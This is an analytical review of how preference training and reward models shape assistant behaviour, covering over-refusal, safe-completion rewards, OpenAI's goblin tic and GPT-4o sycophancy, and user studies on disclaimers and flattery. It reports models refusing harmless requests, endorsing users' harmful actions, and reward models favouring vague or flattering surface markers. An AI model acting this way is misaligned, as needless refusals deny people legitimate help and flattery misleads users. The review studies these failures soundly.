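The strongest evidence for a mistaken reward comes from a failed training run at OpenAI. Mu and colleagues' first model trained on human safety ratings refused every harmless prompt in their evaluation. Its training data contained many refusals that had won comparisons on harmful prompts, but only a third of the harmless prompts came with a refusal that had lost, so winning refusals outnumbered losing ones three to one. A scorer that could detect refusals but couldn't tell harmful requests from harmless ones would learn from that ratio to give refusals a bonus of ln 3, or about 1.1 points. The real reward model was less crude, but it scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers.

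The researchers then put a refusal among the losing responses to every harmless prompt. The retrained model refused about 16 percent of harmless prompts in OpenAI's internal test. The policy on what to refuse hadn't changed, so the earlier lack of these examples seems to have caused most of the needless refusals. Safety data made up only about 1 percent of the reward model's training comparisons, so a small imbalance can apparently have a large effect on how often a model refuses.

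Röttger and colleagues propose a related explanation, lexical overfitting. If words like "kill" appeared mostly in harmful requests during safety training, a model could learn to refuse any request containing them. Suppose 95 of 100 training requests with "kill" are harmful. A rule that refuses them all is right 95 percent of the time, but adding 90 harmless requests about killing processes and houseplants would make it right only half the time. This explanation fits the kinds of mistakes Llama 2 made, but Röttger and colleagues couldn't check it because Meta hadn't published the training data.

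Refusals depend on system prompts and written policy as well as training examples. Removing Llama 2's system prompt cut its full refusals from 38 to 14 percent without retraining. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes an earlier OpenAI policy that called for refusal whenever a prompt too closely resembled a request for advice on wrongdoing. A model that followed such a policy faithfully would refuse some harmless requests.

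Developers may also have accepted needless refusals for the sake of safety. Röttger and colleagues think this can be reasonable, and suggest that OpenAI may have wanted GPT-4 to be especially careful with private information. GPT-4 fully refused 52 percent of questions about the private details of fictional characters, but hardly any other harmless questions. Mu and colleagues could adjust the balance between safety and needless refusals by changing the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts in training.

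Lambert argues that the training method is wrongly blamed for the failures of 2023. He says developers' data guidelines set the balance between caution and helpfulness, while system prompts and separate safety filters also affected what users saw. In his lecture, he attributes the refusals to "an overly cautious period of development", when safety was one of the few things developers could reliably steer with human feedback, and says the problem faded quickly. The blocks on Fable 5 support his point about filters, but they also suggest that the problem has partly moved to those filters.

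His defence of the method is only partly convincing. In the same lecture he lists over-refusals among the signs of over-optimisation, and OpenAI's failed run produced far more refusals than its developers wanted. Caution may explain why developers accept a high refusal rate and release models that treat a Linux process as a living being, but it hardly explains why the models make that mistake, which is better explained by gaps in the training examples.

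### Scoring the answer instead of the decision

In August 2025 OpenAI described a different approach, safe-completion training, which it had used for GPT-5. Earlier safety training taught models to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues argue that this earlier approach fails when a request could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, because the same information may be harmless in outline but dangerous in detail.

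The model first imitates three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal with a reason and an alternative. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

r = h · s

where s is safety and h is helpfulness, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness can be direct, if the response does what the user asked, or indirect, if it offers a clear explanation and relevant alternatives. Some invented scores for a risky request show the effect:

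| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous detail | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General guidance and a relevant alternative | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Because the safety and helpfulness scores are multiplied, an answer with a safety score of zero gets a total of zero, however helpful it is. A bare refusal also scores low because it helps so little. On the question about killing a process, a correct answer would score close to 1 and an apology close to 0.

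Yuan and colleagues compared two otherwise similar models, one trained with refusals and one with safe completions, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. A language model graded the safe-completion model as safer on ambiguous requests and about equally safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. Among safe responses, that model's scored slightly higher for helpfulness on harmless and ambiguous requests, and more than a point higher on a four-point scale on malicious ones.

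Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, against 87 percent for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30 percent. GPT-5 did similarly well against o3, an older OpenAI model trained with refusals, but those two also differ in many other ways.

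OpenAI organised all of these tests. The biomedical study is independent, but it provides only indirect evidence. GPT-5 refused none of the RareBench items, but two Claude models also refused none, so the result can't be attributed to safe completions.

The large gain on malicious requests needs careful interpretation because the helpfulness scale gives a bare refusal 1 point, a response that teaches the user about safety 2, and one that offers useful alternatives 3. A model can therefore gain a point by adding a paragraph of safety advice the user already knows.

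In one of OpenAI's own training examples, a user asks whether they could pay for gum and walk out of a shop with earbuds in their bag. The assistant refuses, explains that theft is illegal and advises the user to "save up and buy them legitimately". By contrast, when GPT-5 declined to give technical details for igniting fireworks, it offered advice a professional could use, naming the relevant fire-safety standards and suggesting that the user ask the manufacturer for data sheets. Both responses consist of an objection, a reason and an alternative, so a policy could learn this form and fill it with either kind of advice.

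Vague answers may also have an advantage. They rarely contain dangerous detail, so they will score high on safety, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models tend to overrate vagueness. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the decision to refuse but steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives. Models could learn to imitate these too if a grader checks only that an alternative is present. A researcher could test for this with Fan and Yoon's deletion test, by removing the specific alternatives from a refusal, leaving the sympathetic and cautionary sentences, and checking how far the helpfulness score falls.

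## Phrases, flattery and disclaimers in deployed assistants

Outside researchers can count the phrases in an assistant's answers, but only its developers can see the rewards and training data behind them. Developers occasionally publish what they find, and the fullest public account so far is about the word "goblin".

### How "goblin" spread

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked to include those words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The words appeared in metaphors, and OpenAI didn't find them especially alarming at the time.

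GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins even more often, and a second analysis traced most of the mentions to one of the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. This personality, called Nerdy, produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its system prompt partly explains this, since it included the instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

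OpenAI then examined the reward used to train this personality. It used Codex, its coding assistant, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward was higher for the outputs with these words.

Two outputs for the same task differ in many ways, so these were not counterfactual pairs. A playful answer is more likely to mention a goblin, and a reward for playfulness should score it higher even if the goblin itself has no effect. OpenAI also doesn't give the size of the bonus or the number of datasets. If there were 21, for example, 16 of them would make 76.2 percent, and a reward unaffected by goblins would reach at least that percentage by chance in about one audit in 75.

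The most important finding is that the habit spread beyond the responses that were rewarded. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. For example, if goblins went from 1 to 10 in every hundred Nerdy answers, they might have gone from 1 to 10 in every ten thousand others. Under the amplification formula, a rare word would rise by the same factor everywhere only if the reward applied everywhere. The model apparently learned the habit without limiting it to the Nerdy personality. OpenAI's analysis covered only the creatures, so it can't show whether disclaimers spread in the same way.

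Reusing outputs probably made the habit harder to remove. Developers often train a model to imitate answers generated during earlier reinforcement learning. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins. Goblins then appeared more often in the model's answers, which became training examples. A search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A model can therefore keep using a marker after the developer removes the reward that encouraged it, because the marker remains in the training examples.

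OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI added an instruction for Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

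OpenAI published no absolute rates, so the 175 percent rise could have started from one answer in a thousand or one in a million. Nobody outside the company can repeat the analysis without its rewards and training data. The fall in goblin mentions after March is also weak evidence that the reward caused them, because retiring the personality that produced two thirds of them would have lowered the count whatever the cause. Training the same model with and without the reward would be a stronger test, but OpenAI doesn't report one.

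OpenAI also concedes that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. This is compatible with its explanation, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes, but it leaves the source of the first goblin references unexplained. There is fairly good evidence that the reward amplified the habit and that the habit then spread, but much weaker evidence that the reward created it.

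### The GPT-4o update

Flattery is harder to detect than an out-of-place word such as "goblin", because there is no single word to count. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model available in ChatGPT since May 2024. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about their mental health.

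In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more detailed. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

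Each change had looked beneficial by itself. To see how this can happen, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.6 points higher. If only one new signal is added, the honest answer still leads by 0.4 points, so testing each signal separately reveals no problem. If both are added, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points.

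OpenAI also tested the combined update before release. It did well on the standard evaluations, and the small share of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had just started to reward, so a model that had learned to win approval would be expected to do well on them. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it, which it later called the wrong decision.

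By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's comparison of the two versions is reasonable evidence that the update caused the flattery, but it doesn't show which change was responsible. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It published no measurements of flattery before and after the update, and no results for a version without the new reward. It also saw cases in which memory made the flattery worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

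The first post describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a regular part of how OpenAI teaches its models, but the second describes a reward based on them as an addition in this update. Perhaps OpenAI had previously used the ratings less directly. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, took this to be the first such reward, and he considers any use of thumbs-up data risky. If the ratings did contribute to the flattery, the scorer may have learned correctly that users liked the flattering answers.

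### Overused words

Researchers who can't see a company's rewards have to reconstruct the process from public models and their own raters. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tried this for words that people associate with AI-written text, such as "delve" and "intricate". They compared a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta before and after it learned to follow instructions and human preferences. They gave both versions the first half of each of 9,853 abstracts from medical papers published in 2020 and had them continue the text.

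The trained version used "underscore" 125 times per million words, compared with 4 for the untrained version. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4, an increase of more than 8,000 percent, though that percentage is imprecise because the untrained version used the word only once or twice in 2.3 million words. But the trained version used 814 words significantly more often than the untrained one, and 813 of them significantly more often than the human authors did in the real second halves.

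Preference training was only one difference between the two versions, so Juzek and Ward also tested whether raters like the overused words. They had the trained Llama write many abstracts from the same keywords, then chose 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length, one with many overused words and one with few. They left out words such as "delve" that raters might have recognised as a sign of AI. To imitate the workforce AI companies often hire, they recruited 400 people from English-speaking countries in the Global South, mostly in Africa. They excluded nearly half of the participants, mainly for failing attention checks, and kept 4,039 ratings.

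Raters chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4 percent of the time. That is a Bradley-Terry gap of about 0.10, and with β at 0.1, training would multiply the odds of that abstract by about 2.6. So a preference too slight for any rater to notice could in principle produce a noticeable habit in the model.

The result is less certain than Juzek and Ward suggest. Their main test treats every rating as independent, although about 213 people judged the same 30 pairs. They also fitted a regression that allows for differences between raters and pairs, but its reported test compares the 52.4 percent with zero when it should compare it with 50 percent. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the preference is only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split and could easily be due to chance.

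When the abstract with more overused words contained "nuanced", raters chose it only 46.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.5 percent for the other pairs. Raters may therefore dislike "nuanced", the word whose frequency rose most. Juzek and Ward hadn't planned this comparison, and they think the word may just have stood out. They also didn't train a model on the ratings, so the experiment can't show that raters' preferences produce the vocabulary. They suggest that raters who skim unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality. If so, those words would be surface markers, like a reassuring disclaimer.

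### The decline of explicit disclaimers

Medical disclaimers have become much rarer in newer models, which is not what we would expect if preference training always favoured signs of responsibility. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions, asking each question three times. The questions came from common internet searches and were reviewed by a physician. On average, 26.3 percent of answers from the 2022 model contained a medical disclaimer, compared with 12.4 percent for 2023 models, 7.5 percent for 2024 models and 0.97 percent for 2025 models.

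The study counted as disclaimers only explicit statements about the model's own limits, such as "I am an AI" or "I am not qualified to give medical advice". It deliberately excluded recommendations to consult a physician, so an answer that says only "check with your pharmacist" contains no disclaimer under this definition.

The yearly averages come from very different sets of models. The 2022 figure covers only GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the 2025 figure covers four models. Sharma and colleagues estimated a fall of 8.1 percentage points a year by fitting a straight line to just four yearly averages. They collected all the answers in early 2025, so the years are the models' release years.

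The figures for individual models are more convincing, because the rate fell at every developer for which the paper gives separate results:

| Developer | Share of answers with an explicit disclaimer, oldest model first |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo 26.3%, GPT-4 16.5%, GPT-4 Turbo 14.7%, GPT-4.5 0% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash 57.2%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus 7.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.5%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.8% |
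| xAI | Grok Beta 6%, Grok 3 0% |

Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for most of the 2024 average. If 7.5 percent is a simple average over that year's nine models, the other eight averaged about 1.3 percent, so explicit disclaimers had nearly disappeared outside Google by 2024.

Disclaimers also weren't most common where a wrong answer might be most dangerous. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the OpenAI model that used them most often, included one in 80.7 percent of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3 percent of those about medication safety and drug interactions.

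Sharma and colleagues report a similar decline for questions about medical images, from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025, but the second figure doesn't fit their own results. Gemini 2.0 Flash still added disclaimers to 26.9 percent of its answers about mammograms, 68.8 percent about chest X-rays and 26.0 percent about skin. A simple average over the four models from 2025 would be about 10 percent, so the decline would still be large, but much smaller than reported.

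### Referrals in newer assistants

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), an audit of newer models, found that they very often advise seeing a professional. The audit tested 41 models from eight developers on 19 mental health cases. Each case had three versions, written as if by a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a relative, or the patient. Each model answered five questions about each version, three times each, for a total of 35,055 responses. GPT-5.6 Luna then recorded separately whether each response advised consulting a professional and whether it said that the model was an AI, not a doctor or not qualified.

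| Perspective of the question | Advises consulting a professional | Disclaims competence |
|---|---|---|
| Caregivers and patients | 95% | 14% |
| Clinicians | 66% | 6% |
| All responses | 85% | 11% |

Advice to "check with your pharmacist" would count in the middle column here but not at all in the earlier study, so the 85 percent doesn't contradict the 0.97 percent. The closest comparison is between 0.97 and 11 percent, and even that doesn't show that disclaimers have returned. Both studies tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, and its rate on mental health questions was 80.7 percent in the first but 12 percent for patients in the second. The model may have changed between studies, but the questions and detection methods also differed. With such a large gap for the same named model, the two studies can't establish a single trend from 2022 to 2026.

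The referral figure is also less reliable than it looks. On a validation sample, human coders judged that 74 percent of responses advised consulting a professional, while GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 85 percent. Two coders reading the same response agreed 77 percent of the time, which is not much more than they would by chance when referrals are so common. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.39 for referrals and 0.79 for disclaimers of competence. The difference is probably because "I'm not a doctor" is easier to recognise than a referral. The coding guide counted phrases such as "your prescriber will monitor" as referrals, though many readers might take them as descriptions of treatment.

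Disclaimer rates varied widely around the average. Twenty-one of the 41 models disclaimed competence in fewer than 2 percent of responses, but Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91 percent. Some newer models disclaim competence much less often than their predecessors. In responses to patients, the rate was 31 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. But Grok 4.6 still included a disclaimer 40 percent of the time, and Flathers and colleagues found no clear pattern across developers or generations.

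Models adjust their caution to the apparent reader. It makes sense to refer clinicians less often, since they are already professionals. But the versions of each case also differed in other ways. The clinician's version named the diagnosis in all 17 cases that described a condition, while the other two versions named it in only six or seven and otherwise described symptoms. A model may therefore have recommended an assessment because nobody had made a diagnosis.

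In one case, the referral seems to have replaced information. Lisdexamfetamine is the only medicine that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked simply what they would recommend, models named it in 92 percent of responses to clinicians, 36 percent to caregivers and 18 percent to patients. When asked specifically about medication, they recommended it to 79 percent of patients, so most of the models could produce the name. Twenty models never named it to patients unprompted, but in a separate task they rated it a good choice for patients, with an average of 2.2 on a scale from −3 to 3.

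Of the 265 responses to caregivers and patients that mentioned the drug, 191 also mentioned a prescriber and only 4 gave a dose. Of the 240 such responses to clinicians, 57 mentioned a prescriber and 70 gave a dose. The answers to caregivers and patients partly resemble the bare disclaimer about medicines, but there may be a good reason to leave out the drug. Flathers and colleagues note that it carries significant risks in bulimia and anorexia, which a model could mistake for binge-eating disorder if it has only a patient's description.

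Other caveats contained more information. A patient can learn about a benzodiazepine's risks from "tolerance and dependence develop quickly", but not from "I'm not a doctor". Of 541 responses that mentioned a benzodiazepine for generalised anxiety, 539 also warned of dependence, gave a time limit or said that it wasn't a first choice. The search accepted words as general as "avoid" and "limited", so some of these warnings may have been vague.

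The audit also counted phrases that suggest scientific support. In responses about therapy, 47 percent called an option "evidence-based" and 26 percent called one the "gold standard", but few cited the organisations that publish treatment guidelines. NICE, which issues guidance in England, appeared in about 4 percent. The phrases may well be accurate, because the most frequently recommended therapies include established treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy, but without a citation readers have no source to check them against.

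### Possible causes

Neither study can explain these patterns, because both compare finished models whose training differed in many ways. Sharma and colleagues say they can't attribute the decline to particular design changes. They found that models that diagnosed images more accurately tended to add fewer disclaimers (correlation −0.64), which might mean that developers or raters saw less need for disclaimers in those models. But newer models could also be more accurate and add fewer disclaimers without one causing the other.

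Preference training could have contributed to the decline. Reward models tend to give lower scores to expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not qualified to give medical advice", while medical rubrics often reward referrals. Together, these incentives would make explicit disclaimers rare and referrals common, which is roughly the pattern in newer models. This explanation is a guess, and without a comparable count of referrals in 2022, nobody can tell whether referrals replaced the disclaimers or were always this common.

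Developers may also have asked for fewer disclaimers. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for how models should behave. A summary by OpenAI describes the default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". If a document like this rules out needless caveats, and developers train the assistant to follow it, disclaimers will decline even if no scorer has made a mistake.

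Written guidance does not reliably show how models behave. OpenAI's Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o. *SpecEval* (2025) used language models to judge how well 16 models followed such documents. GPT-4.1 averaged 79 percent on the Model Spec but scored lower on key statements, such as the one about regulated advice. OpenAI's models did better at avoiding judgemental refusals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84 percent on Anthropic's constitution.

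A developer could look for the cause by tracing disclaimers through training, as OpenAI did with mentions of goblins. The developer should count "I am not a doctor" and "see a doctor" separately, since training may have made one rarer and the other more common.

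## Whether disclaimers, hedges and warm tones help users

Only studies with users can test whether a disclaimer helps the person who reads it. Tracing the disclaimer through training would explain only how it got into the answer, and even a good answer doesn't guarantee a good decision. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial, three language models working alone identified the relevant medical conditions in 94.9 percent of cases. People who used the same models identified them in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, no better than people who used other sources of their choice.

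Studies of wording use four measures, which don't always change together. When a user reads a warning about two medicines with a disclaimer attached, researchers can measure whether the user notices the disclaimer, how much the user claims to trust the assistant, whether the user follows the answer (reliance), and whether the user's final decision is correct (accuracy). Only accuracy comes close to the outcome the disclaimer is supposed to improve. If a disclaimer makes people rely less on an assistant, their decisions will improve when the assistant is wrong and get worse when it is right.

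### A hedge that helped

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers adapted from real Microsoft Copilot answers and presented as coming from a fictional search assistant. A fourth group had no assistant. Everyone could search the internet. The assistant was wrong on four of the eight questions.

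One group saw answers without hedges. For the other two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The answers were otherwise identical.

| Group | Same answer as the assistant | Correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
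| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No assistant | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person hedges significantly reduced reliance and improved accuracy, but the impersonal ones had no significant effect on either. People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the assistant in future (2.91 against 3.25 on a five-point scale), although they rated its trustworthiness about the same. A developer who measured only willingness to use the assistant would therefore have rated the most helpful wording poorly.

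The experiment by Kim and colleagues is good evidence that a hedge can improve users' decisions, but the benefit probably depended on how often the assistant was wrong. They assigned hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. A first-person hedge raised users' accuracy from 43.6 to 52.0 percent when the assistant was wrong and lowered it from 92.2 to 89.2 percent when the assistant was right. At these rates, random hedges improve overall accuracy only if the assistant is wrong more than about 26 percent of the time. The threshold is about 43 percent for impersonal hedges, which lowered accuracy more when the assistant was right. These thresholds are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that random hedging would make users slightly less accurate if the assistant were right 95 percent of the time.

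The hedges may also have made people more careful with the answers that had none. In the first-person group, people were correct on 75.7 percent of questions with hedged answers and 73.6 percent of those with unhedged answers, which is not a significant difference. Both figures are well above the 63.9 percent for the group that saw no hedges, though the comparison is rough because it draws on separate statistical models. Seeing a few hedges may have been enough for people to learn that the assistant makes mistakes. The first-person group still did no better than people who had no assistant.

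Most participants who saw hedges (102 of 186) thought the assistant used them when it couldn't answer a particular question well. A few were more cynical, and one thought the purpose was "to absolve it of responsibility" for mistakes.

The phrasing of an answer can greatly change how often people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4 percent of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68 percent of those that began "I would answer it's" and 96 percent of those that began "I am certain it's". These figures don't show whether people relied on the right answers, which matters because reward models tend to score the confident phrases higher.

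### General disclaimers

Many chat services display the same notice with every answer. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT's notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. They had ChatGPT write a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. In the first experiment, 603 American adults read either this article or an unrelated one, then rated their trust in AI-generated information and their agreement with claims about the economy.

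The article made people agree more with the claims it supported, and adding the disclaimer didn't significantly change their agreement or their trust. For agreement, the results were almost six times as likely if the disclaimer had no effect as if it had one. For trust, the ratio was only about 1.6, so a small effect remains possible.

Another group first read a 174-word explanation of why AI systems produce biased or false statements. The explanation lowered their trust in AI-generated information but not their agreement with the article. Spearing and colleagues suggest that these readers became suspicious but didn't know enough about economics to find the flaws.

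A second experiment, with 620 people, tested a short correction that said fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading and summarised the main criticisms of the theory. The correction did reduce agreement, but not significantly more than the explanation alone, so the experiment doesn't prove that specific information works better than a general warning. Combining the correction with a longer version of the explanation worked best, and the article then had no detectable effect.

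General disclaimers sometimes help. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared three ways to improve people's use of a language model's advice on two sets of difficult questions. On questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, a disclaimer that stayed on the screen worked best. It improved appropriate reliance (following good advice and rejecting bad advice) without significantly increasing the time people took. The other two methods, highlighting uncertain words and withholding direct answers, reduced reliance on bad advice but slowed people down.

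The results may differ because an LSAT question contains most of what a person needs to solve it, so someone who doubts the advice can work through the question again. An article about tax policy gives a doubtful reader less of the information needed to check it. The participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment could search the internet, and they reported doing so more often for answers with first-person hedges. A warning may therefore help mainly when users can act on it. No experiment has compared the same disclaimer with and without a means of checking, so this explanation is only a guess.

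*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) asked 115 people to judge 15 chatbot conversations about health problems. On a seven-point scale, they rated their trust about two points lower when the advice was inaccurate, but a confident or tentative tone made little difference. Even so, 36 percent accepted inaccurate advice about a headache with visual disturbance. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. The study adds little, however, because the conversations differed in several ways at once and it counted "I am an AI and cannot diagnose" and "Please consult a healthcare provider" as the same kind of disclaimer.

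Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, varied the position of disclaimers in a survey of 52 people and found no significant effect on how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. The average rating was 3.40 out of 5 with a bold disclaimer at the end of the text and 3.12 with no disclaimer. If people report being influenced by a disclaimer they never saw, their answers are a poor measure of whether they noticed one. One respondent said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence. This is a plausible way for a disclaimer to backfire, but the survey is too small to show how often it happens.

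### Uncertainty about particular answers

An assistant can also show how uncertain it is about a particular answer, or about parts of it. This may be more useful than a fixed notice, depending on how the assistant presents the uncertainty. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment with three formats, which marked uncertainty for individual tokens, relations within the answer, or the whole answer.

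Marking uncertainty in individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often but didn't make them better at spotting its errors. Perhaps they assumed the unmarked words had been confirmed. Marking it in relations didn't change how often people agreed with the AI, but they clicked fewer links, searched the web less, and said they relied more on the AI and its uncertainty information. They seem to have used the markings instead of checking. Marking it for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers.

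Two of the formats for marking uncertainty in detail had effects that a developer would probably want to avoid, even though such markings look more careful than a phrase like "I'm not sure". Whether the markings helped also depends on how well they matched the AI's errors. If they matched poorly, people were right to ignore them.

### Advice to see a professional

Newer assistants very often refer users to professionals, but the evidence on whether users follow this advice comes from surveys rather than randomised experiments. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns who had used chatbots for emotional support. Chatbots had suggested professional or crisis support to 89.1 percent of them, and 97.9 percent of those people approved of the suggestion. Both figures were the highest for any chatbot behaviour in the survey.

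However, people who had received the suggestion were not detectably more likely to contact a professional. Their odds of doing so were 1.09 times those of people who had not received it (95 percent confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86), so the true effect could be a substantial increase or a substantial decrease. Even a useful effect would be hard to detect because so few people had received no referral. Chatbots may also be more likely to refer people in greater distress, which could hide a real benefit or make one appear where there is none.

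The association was clearer for suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer. People who received this suggestion had twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted, and the suggestion was more strongly associated with contacting a professional than a professional referral was. Among 98 people who answered a question about delaying action on suicidal or self-harm urges, delay correlated most strongly with help in organising their thoughts (0.39). These associations don't establish causes either, because people with supportive friends may mention those friends to a chatbot, which then suggests contacting them.

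In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had used conversational AI during a mental health crisis, 20 percent reported seeking professional care afterwards. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have done so anyway. Researchers could randomly assign people to receive the same supportive answer with or without a referral, then ask some weeks later whether they had contacted anyone. Withholding the referral from people in crisis might be unethical, but researchers could still compare a generic referral with one that names a specific service.

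### Flattery in a neutral tone

The largest experiments with users concern flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They report that the models did so 49 percent more often than people. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time. The paper's chart labels each model with its difference from that rate, so the 49 percent is probably a difference in percentage points.

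The models also endorsed 47 percent of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Another test used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The models sided with the writer in 51 percent of the cases where the forum had decided the writer was in the wrong.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. Participants in the first two imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a flattering or a critical model over eight rounds of chat. The table shows how flattery changed their average ratings, compared with criticism:

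| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, stated source varied | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

In the live chats, people's belief that they were right rose by about one point on a seven-point scale. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Those who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault in 75 percent of these messages, compared with 50 percent for those who had been flattered.

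The first experiment also varied the tone, making half of the replies warm and human-like and the other half neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on people's belief that they were right or on their willingness to repair the relationship, and it didn't significantly change the effect of flattery on either. Neutral replies that endorsed someone's behaviour seem to have done about as much harm as warm ones. Most of the harm therefore came from the endorsement, so training an assistant to sound less warm would probably not prevent it.

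Style alone can therefore explain only part of the problem. A scorer that penalised gushing language could produce an assistant that gives the same bad advice in a neutral voice, and users might find it more credible. Participants often called the flattering models "objective" or "fair", and in the second experiment flattery had a stronger effect on people who saw its source as more objective. In the medicine example, too, removing the pleasant tone from the bare disclaimer would not add the missing warning.

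In the second experiment, some people were told that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. People trusted the supposed AI less and rated its replies lower, but those replies influenced them just as much. Spearing and colleagues found the same split between trust and reliance with their explanation of AI errors.

Participants also rated flattering replies about 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and were about 13 percent more willing to use the model that gave them again. Training on such ratings would reward the same flattering replies that made people less willing to apologise.

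The experiments had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as endorsement, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. The non-significant result for tone doesn't prove that tone has no effect. Being less willing to apologise is a worse outcome only if the person was in the wrong. The forum had settled that for the imagined disputes, but according to the paper's 2025 preprint, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations in the live chats, so some of those participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

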